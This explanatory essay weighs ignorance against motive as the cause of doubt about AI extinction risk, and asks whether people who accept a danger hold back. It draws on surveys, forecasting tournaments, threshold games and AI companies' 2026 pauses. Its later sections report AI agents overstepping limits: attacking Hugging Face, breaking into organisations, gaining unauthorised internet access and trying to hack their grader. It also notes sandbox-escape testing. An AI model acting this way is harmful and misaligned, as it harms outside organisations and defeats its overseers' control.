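In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants read a scientific claim that somebody disputed. They believed the claim more strongly if the person disputing it had a vested interest, with an average rating of 6.06 compared with 5.67 if the person had none. Only participants with greater scientific literacy took the vested interest into account. Knowledge can therefore protect people against doubts that someone is paid to raise, provided they can find out who is paying. A rule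 that made companies disclose such payments would most help people who know some science, and teaching science would do more good where such a rule existed.

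## Do people reject existential risk because they misunderstand it or because they do not want to believe it?

In May 2023 many leading AI researchers and company heads signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other people who know as much about AI think the risk is negligible. The cognitive and motivational explanations of climate denial could both apply here, and an unprecedented danger is especially easy to misjudge. But the evidence may also be weak enough for honest, well-informed people to disagree about it.

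A clear explanation would help someone who has never heard the arguments, but it might do little for someone whose career depends on rejecting them. Someone who knows the arguments and finds them weak would need better evidence to be persuaded.

### A danger without a precedent

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied it to extinction in a 2008 essay, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. Many homeowners refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily, apparently because they can't picture a flood worse than the ones they remember. People may underestimate the risk of human extinction for the same reason, since nobody has lived through one.

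Yudkowsky also discusses scope neglect, the tendency to ignore how large a harm is. In one experiment, people were willing to pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds and $88 to save 200,000. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, takes the size of the harm into account in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, where it calculates that a 1% chance of all eight billion people dying is as bad, on average, as the certain death of 80 million. But scope neglect affects how much people care about extinction, not whether they think it could happen.

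Some errors make people overestimate a risk. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely both a break and a Soviet invasion of Poland were. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because a break with an invasion is only one of the ways a break could happen. A detailed story about an AI that escapes, copies itself and builds a virus can seem likelier than it is for the same reason. If the story has five steps and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has only a 17% chance, although other stories could lead to the same outcome.

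*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) adds that even highly educated people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. People who expect slower growth will find a forecast of sudden AI progress unrealistic, whatever they want to be true.

All of these errors could affect someone who had heard the arguments for AI risk, but many AI experts have barely heard them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The less familiar people were with the term, the more they tended to agree that talk of catastrophic risks is overstated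 (a correlation of −0.23). Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion, and the causation may run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. About a tenth of the sample worked on safety, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the academics, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation. Respondents may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the sample agreed that advanced AIs will develop a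 drive for self-preservation, which is a large part of what instrumental convergence means.

An experiment within the survey tested whether reading would change people's minds. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that a few minutes of reading won't convince many sceptics.

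### Salaries, friends and fear

The novelist Upton Sinclair used to tell audiences that it is difficult to get a man to understand something "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it". Employees of AI companies often earn very large salaries, and many also own shares that would lose most of their value if governments stopped AGI development.

People can lose more than money by admitting that they believe in AI risk. The AI researcher Jeff Clune, whom PauseAI quotes, recalls that it was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to say you were worried. Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent modern AI and now warns about it, says it is hard to accept that your life's work might be dangerous, and that he "didn't want to think too much about it". Fear may also lead people to deny the risk. A parent who believes that AI will probably kill everyone has to live with that thought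 every day, and can escape it by deciding that the people who warn about AI are cranks.

Clune describes a reason for silence rather than disbelief, but silence can lead others to disbelieve. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers at a conference are worried, but only 15 of them say so, while all 40 unworried researchers speak freely. The audience hears from 55 people and concludes that only about 27% of the field is worried. A student who then dismisses the danger is making an honest mistake, caused by other people's motives for staying silent.

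Field's survey provides a rough test of Sinclair's remark. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people in industry averaged 3.57 on the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, and academics averaged 3.27. That difference fits Sinclair's remark, but only about 18 respondents were from industry. They also agreed less than academics that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29), the opposite of what one would expect from people protecting their salaries.

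Field also found that people who wanted AGI soon tended to think misbehaving AIs could always be turned off, while those who never wanted it tended to disagree. This could be wishful thinking, but it could equally be sound reasoning, since anyone who believes AIs can always be turned off has less reason to delay AGI.

According to tsvibt, people find wishful thinking harder when a danger is near and concrete. Hardly anyone jumps off a roof because they have persuaded themselves that they can fly. Knowledge can also make an invisible danger concrete. If a nurse tried to draw your blood with a needle she had just used on a patient with HIV, you would pull your arm away, although you have never seen a virus. Greater intelligence might make the danger of AGI concrete in the same way.

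Few very intelligent people work on reducing the risk from AI, so it isn't obvious that greater intelligence leads people to do so. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* makes this point and adds that ten years ago one could have replied that these people had never thought about the risk. The commenter considers that excuse out of date and infers that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence.

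But people can believe in a danger and still leave it to others, so their choice of work is a poor measure of their beliefs. The excuse that they don't know the arguments may still hold, since many of Field's machine learning experts had barely heard the main terms. If even these experts haven't studied the arguments, a brilliant mathematician or surgeon may not have either. The commenter could still be right that intelligence doesn't lead people to look for such arguments on their own.

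Accusations of motivated reasoning are also easy to reverse. People who warn about AI may have jobs at safety organisations, friends who share their fears, and reputations that would suffer if the danger were imaginary. An AI company might gain from playing down the danger, because customers and regulators would worry less, or from exaggerating it, because a technology that could end the world sounds valuable. Many people who believe in the danger would love to be wrong, since they think safe AGI could cure the diseases that threaten their families. If people can find a motive for any belief, finding one is no evidence that the belief is false. Seeing whether people change their beliefs when their interests change would be more informative.

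### Informed people who still disagree

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The estimates range from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). These experts all know the arguments. But according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they have no past cases to count and no standard method of calculation, so each estimate combines one person's guesses about how soon AGI will come, how hard alignment is and how well governments will respond.

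Two experts can disagree hugely about the risk of catastrophe without either being ignorant or dishonest, because moderate differences in their guesses about each step multiply. If catastrophe requires four things to happen, and one expert gives each a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, that expert's total risk is 0.8%. An expert who gives each of them 80% gets 41%, about 50 times as much.

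In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and debated them. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting near-term events. The organisers hoped that debate, teamwork and cash prizes would bring the two groups' forecasts closer, but the forecasts mostly failed to converge, according to *the extinction tournament* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* reports that superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%.

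The participants may have had too little time to understand each other, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it for a study called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

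The sceptics and the concerned group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain most of the gap between their forecasts. Doubts that powerful AI is coming can't explain it either, because both groups put the chance of AI that beats humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics put the chance that it would lead to one at about 0.13%, and the concerned group at about 23%.

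The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fate of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, and the concerned group around 2045.

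The two groups also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would discover that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. But learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average. The simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra that the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 are related evidence, and sceptics who asked for demonstrations instead of theory should take them seriously.

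Motives could still influence what people believe about the risk. The concerned participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by people in the effective altruism movement, where many fear AI. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who may have learned to value caution about dramatic predictions. Both groups would have treated a change of mind among their peers as strong evidence. This could be conformity, but the Forecasting Research Institute thinks it more likely that participants would expect people they trust to have seen something new.

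The study had only 22 participants, all with strong views at the start, so it can't show how common any of this is among sceptics in general. Some of the sceptics also said they weren't dismissing the danger, since they considered even a 1% risk high.

One might settle the matter by trusting whichever group, superforecasters or experts, makes better predictions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance.

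But the experts were not better forecasters overall. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts may expect all technology to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts was almost unrelated to how large they thought the long-term risks were.

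More recent forecasts show that sceptical people do respond to evidence about AI progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute compared answers from 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and in April and May 2026. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. The superforecasters now expect AI to master eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

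This is hard to explain if the superforecasters had been refusing to look at the evidence. However, people can expect AI to have a large impact without expecting it to be dangerous. About 70% of the superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. The published results do not include new forecasts of extinction, so they don't show whether the disagreement about catastrophe has narrowed too.

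### Why the public objects

Most people have never spent 80 hours on the subject. In an online survey of 1,101 Americans, 342 disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and wrote why. Researchers sorted the answers into themes, and an answer could fit more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing with the statement | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
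| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI will bring benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The danger is science fiction | 3% |

The most common reason is that people give priority to other risks, such as nuclear war or climate change. They can do this while accepting that AI might kill everyone. In another survey about the same statement, only 13% of Americans said there was no chance of extinction from AI.

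Several of the other answers look like cognitive errors. Some people wrote that an AI can only do what someone has programmed it to do, which is untrue of modern systems that learn from data. Others seemed to think a danger that doesn't exist yet needs no attention yet. That would follow only if people could be sure of noticing it in time and dealing with it quickly.

The survey can't rule out that some people reject existential risk because they don't want to believe it. People who reject an idea out of fear or loyalty rarely know it, and few would write it down if they did. A respondent may write "it's science fiction" when he actually rejects the risk because his friends would laugh at him for believing it. Correcting him might then only lead him to find another reason.

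Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they gave 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person chose the most and least compelling message from a set of four, and did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

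Trippenbach and colleagues think people reject existential risk for both reasons. Extinction is hard to grasp because it is abstract and unlike anything in people's own lives. People may also not want to believe in it, since terror management theory holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing views. The study can't separate these explanations, but the success of some other themes counts against fear of death as the main one. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are about as frightening, did better than those about extinction. So did messages about children, even though people in focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. This suggests that people are willing to think about death when they can picture how it happens.

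The method also ranks messages only against each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been persuasive. And a person can believe a warning without finding it a good reason to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so the weak response to extinction messages is poor evidence that people disbelieve them.

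### Why climate change is an imperfect guide

Doubt about AI extinction risk is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than doubt about human-caused climate change. Someone who doubts that humans are warming the planet has to explain away a century of temperature records and the agreement of nearly all climate scientists. There is no comparable evidence that AI will kill everyone. No instrument measures the risk, and people can find an expert who agrees with them whether they dismiss it, like Yann LeCun, or fear it, like Eliezer Yudkowsky.

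The share of doubters who have a motive to reject a danger can depend heavily on how strong the evidence for it is. In an example with invented numbers, half of the population has such a motive, and having it makes people 30 percentage points more likely to doubt the danger. When the evidence is strong, 10% of people without the motive and 40% of those with it doubt the danger, so 80% of doubters have the motive. When the evidence is weak, the figures are 50% and 80%, so about 62% of doubters have the motive, which is not much more than the 50% expected if motives made no difference.

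Weak evidence could also give motives more influence over beliefs, because people can more easily believe what they like about a question that nobody can check. tsvibt makes this point about abstract dangers. So motives might influence beliefs about AI more than beliefs about climate, yet be harder to detect.

AI companies have also behaved differently from ExxonMobil, whose scientists forecast global warming accurately while its advertisements cast doubt on it. Some heads of AI companies say in public that their own products could cause a catastrophe. Going by Sinclair's remark, we would expect them to deny the danger, since few people have more money at stake. Some critics reply that such warnings are advertising, or an attempt to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. PauseAI rejects the charge, pointing out that AI companies said almost nothing about these risks until May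 2023 and that many of the scientists who give warnings have nothing to gain. A salary may still affect which conclusion an executive draws, since someone can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also that the world will be safer if their own company builds it first.

Political loyalty is the strongest predictor of Americans' views on climate change, but it seems to matter much less for AI so far. In a 2025 Pew survey, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That question covers much more than extinction, but if the parties were as divided over AI as they are over climate, the answers would probably have shown it. In the message test, Trump voters responded more than others to warnings about weapons of mass destruction, while warnings about extinction did poorly with every group.

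Group loyalty may not yet explain much disbelief in AI risk, but that could change quickly. Views on climate change became a sign of political loyalty only after politicians took sides. If one party made AI risk its cause, supporters of the other might start to reject it out of party loyalty.

### An experiment with job offers

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary what people know and what they stand to gain independently. Stoetzer and Zimmermann did something similar for climate change, but with only $20 at stake, which is a much weaker motive than a job would be.

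Researchers could recruit 1,200 machine learning students and randomly assign them equally well-paid job offers. A third would get an offer from an AI company, a third from an AI safety organisation, and a third to write medical software. Half of each group would also take a week's course on the arguments for and against AI risk. All the students would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 before starting work, because after a year in a job, new facts and new friends could also affect their answers.

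If disbelief comes mainly from ignorance, the course should change estimates by about the same amount in all three groups. If it comes from motives, students with an offer from an AI company should give lower estimates than those with an offer to write medical software. Students with an offer from a safety organisation might give higher ones, which would show that motives affect believers too. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a study with 400 students in each group would detect a five-point difference about four times out of five.

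A third possibility is that neither the course nor the offers would make much difference, as expected if people disagree because the evidence is weak. Researchers could check this by describing a planned safety test, such as one of whether a new model resists being switched off, asking the students how convincing it would be, and then revealing the result. If all three groups changed their estimates by similar amounts, the remedy would be better evidence. If the students with offers from AI companies approved of the test beforehand and found fault with it only after an alarming result, that would be good evidence of motivated reasoning.

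Such a lottery would be expensive, and few employers would agree to hire at random, but a fellowship with more good applicants than places might choose among them that way. The results would also be about people at the start of their careers, and a student with an offer has much less to lose than a researcher like Bengio, who has spent decades building AI.

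## Do those who accept a danger hold back?

An experiment with job offers could show why people believe in a danger, but not whether believers would give anything up to avoid it. Researchers have studied the second question in games where every player knows exactly what will happen if the group does too little, so disbelief can't explain a group's failure.

### Paying to avoid a known loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever money they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all of their remaining money, with a probability the researchers had told them at the start.

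Each player's fair share of the target was €20. The table compares what players would keep on average if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything.

| Risk of losing everything if the group fell short | Kept if all paid €20 | Kept if nobody paid | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups that faced a 10% risk believed in the danger and had good reason to think that the remedy cost too much. Someone who accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe, but thinks this unlikely, might likewise refuse an expensive precaution, although far more than €40 is at stake.

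The failures at 90% are harder to excuse, because everyone would have been much better off paying. Most of the groups that failed came close. A player who expects the others to pay a total of €100 should pay the last €20, but one who hopes they will pay €120 can keep the whole €40. If several players hope for this, the group falls behind. With two rounds left, six players can add at most €48, so a group with only €70 by then can't reach the target, and its players have no reason to keep paying.

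Talking can prevent this. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players in a similar game could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Determined free riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players kept paying for longer when the group was behind. The researchers suggest that climate negotiators may achieve more by using existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics to act.

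### A threshold nobody can see

Milinski's players knew that they needed €120, but with most real dangers, nobody knows how much restraint is enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether this uncertainty matters. Most groups avoided catastrophe when they knew the threshold for it, even if they were unsure how bad it would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure of the threshold.

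In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg then varied how uncertain the threshold was. Each member of a group of ten could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip bought paid all ten members €0.05 each. If the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, each member lost €15.

Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine members buy 135. The tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, buying another of the expensive €1 chips lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten members together, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

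In general, if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, an extra chip within that range is worth this many euros to its buyer:

15/*W* + 0.05

This is more than the €1 price only if *W* is below about 16.

| Where the threshold could be | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 80% |
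| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

No group succeeded in the uncertain games except in the one where the range was narrow enough to make an extra chip worth its price. Players in the others did too little, even though they accepted that doing so would bring a catastrophe.

Better science might narrow the range. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of a narrower range on 240 people in groups of six. At first the players knew only that the target was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others between $108 and $132. Only the more precise warning increased cooperation, and it didn't reliably prevent catastrophe. Even in the narrower range, an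 extra $2 lowered the chance of catastrophe by only about eight percentage points. A player with $20 left stood to lose 90% of it, so that reduction was worth about $1.50, less than the $2 it cost.

Hurlstone and colleagues also note that in earlier experiments with uncertain thresholds, players pledged less than they proposed for the group, and then paid less than they pledged.

### Climate policy

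Governments have behaved much like those players. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement they set a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, but neither their pledges nor their policies are enough to meet it. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments kept all their pledges, and by 2.8°C under existing policies. It also estimated that greenhouse gas emissions reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024.

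Widespread denial can't explain this, because outright deniers are a minority even in the United States, which is more sceptical than most countries. In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2024, the economist Peter Andre and colleagues found that 89% wanted their government to do more, and 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming. But people can say this to an interviewer without giving any money, and 1% of income might not be enough.

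The main obstacle for governments is free riding, which means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. Suppose the world consists of 30 identical countries. Each can cut emissions at a cost of $10 billion, preventing $30 billion of damage that would be spread equally across all 30. A country that cuts alone spends $10 billion to save itself $1 billion, but if all 30 cut, each saves $30 billion for the same $10 billion.

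More alarming science wouldn't necessarily change a country's choice. If each cut prevented five times as much damage, a country that acted alone would still pay $10 billion to save itself $5 billion. It would act alone out of self-interest only if the damage were more than ten times the original figure. Cheaper technology can do more to change the choice. If solar panels brought the cost of the cut below $1 billion, every country would make it without a treaty.

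Beliefs still matter, because voters who deny the danger won't support a treaty that would solve the free-rider problem. People's beliefs about each other matter too. Andre and colleagues found that people thought only 43% of their fellow citizens would give 1% of their income, although 69% said they would. Someone who would pay only if most others did might refuse because of that mistake.

### What AI companies promised

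The heads of the leading AI companies are a good test of whether accepting a danger makes people hold back, because they have said publicly that they accept the danger and they control the projects. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and their companies went on building more capable systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were so weak that researchers could not learn much from them about how dangerous models would behave.

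Anthropic promised to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer in the two-developer game reasons the same way when it expects its rival to race.

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary, but the letter didn't commit anyone to slowing down. Some employees wanted more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for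 safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic then did hold back several times, mostly after something had gone wrong.

| Month (2026) | Company | What it held back | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Its AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face |
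| August | Anthropic | Riskier training tasks and outside cyber tests | Several weeks for the training tasks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training and much internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had gained unauthorised internet access |
| November | Anthropic | The main training run for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

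OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold during the August pause, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It restarted training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic described its own August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

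The attack on Hugging Face also changed what Amodei asked for. In his September essay, he describes a large group of agents that attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. His other reason for slowing down was that AI systems were starting to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of development, and that the United States then seek an agreement with China.

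Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* quotes Altman's reply: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump rejected new guardrails and said, according to Axios, that the only one AI needed was a strong, smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

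OpenAI's pauses show that a company will stop for a few days or weeks after it finds a serious fault, but not that concern about extinction made it stop. A car maker that finds faulty brakes also halts production, because selling the cars would lead to lawsuits and angry customers. OpenAI had similar reasons, since it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pauses also gave OpenAI's engineers time to make repairs it needed anyway.

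Incidents can also change beliefs, because a break-in makes the danger more concrete than an argument does. But incidents are vague warnings. The attack on Hugging Face suggested that dangerous systems might arrive soon, without showing how capable a system would have to be to escape control permanently. In the experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, a vague warning did not increase cooperation.

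Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a company can hold back before an accident. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports Amodei's statement that the delay was proactive and that no security incident had prompted it. But the delay followed a summer of incidents across the industry, including some at Anthropic. If companies hold back only after accidents, they are relying on people surviving the first one.

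### Pressure from rivals

One explanation for such short pauses is that the companies would do more if their rivals did the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced the delay and called for a law that would bind every leading developer. Among other things, he suggests that all companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying 14 days by itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones.

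If rivals are the obstacle to pausing, a company should be willing to pause alone only for as long as its lead lasts. A six-week delay uses up about a third of a four-month lead, but it puts a company with a one-month lead behind. The pauses of 2026 were all short enough to fit this pattern. So was an earlier one, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

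The companies can't easily solve the problem by making a deal with each other. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, may discourage even useful cooperation on safety. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a company that chooses to pause alone runs little legal risk, because it has made no agreement that a court could punish. American law therefore makes pausing together riskier than pausing alone, although a joint pause would remove much of the competitive disadvantage.

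### Believing that one's own lead is safer

Fear of rivals only partly explains why Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable." He worries that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he also expects AI to bring great benefits and thinks people can build it safely. Those would be reasons to continue even if every rival stopped.

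Amodei believes a careful company at the front can improve the whole industry, which he calls a "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. He admits that a company has more influence when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field.

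The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions. He thinks this is a bad bargain if those precautions are inadequate. He also asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei opposes a pause because he fears rivals or because he thinks the risk is manageable.

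In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, says he thinks safety needs many years, whereas Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than many years, Lifland concludes that only an international agreement could make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement.

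Both men accept that AI is dangerous, but they disagree about how hard it is to make safe. So someone who signed the statement on extinction can still fail to hold back because of what they believe about that difficulty. In Milinski's game, everyone accepted that there was a danger, but paying made sense only for those who faced a high enough risk. Motivated reasoning could also lead the head of an AI company to believe that AI will be safest if that company leads.

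### Warnings that serve the company

Critics suspect that AI companies don't mean their warnings. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would face new accusations of this kind. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused the company of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to protect itself from competitors, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The same article reports the journalist Reed Albergotti's view that a slowdown would help the companies financially, since each new generation of models costs far more than the last.

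The November delay came at a convenient moment for Anthropic, less than two weeks after its first public sale of shares raised $81.3 billion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or can check when it starts. The company had already told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month, and it continued to release new products. Its shares rose on the day of the essay, but a major stock index was adding them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

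The prospectus for the share sale also warned that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning is weak evidence of sincerity, because investors can sue a company that hides a risk, which leads lawyers to list every risk they can think of. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the document plays down the danger. Amodei wants the law to slow the process by which AI systems help build their successors, but thezvi says the prospectus presents such systems as central to the company's plans. By his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't build them.

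Some of Amodei's proposals would be strange choices for someone who only wanted protection from competitors. He would let states pass stricter laws, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had obeyed the new rules. The waiting period would delay the leading companies most, because they have the most capable models to learn from. But a rule that slows everyone equally would keep the leader in front. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News also cites, doubts the charge of regulatory capture because capture usually happens quietly over many years, while the debate about AI is public and most people distrust the industry.

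A warning can serve a company's interests and still be sincere. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown, which also suits his company because it sells the chips that AI companies use. What executives give up is better evidence of what they believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have given up weeks of progress and some of their privacy, but nothing that would make them lose their position.

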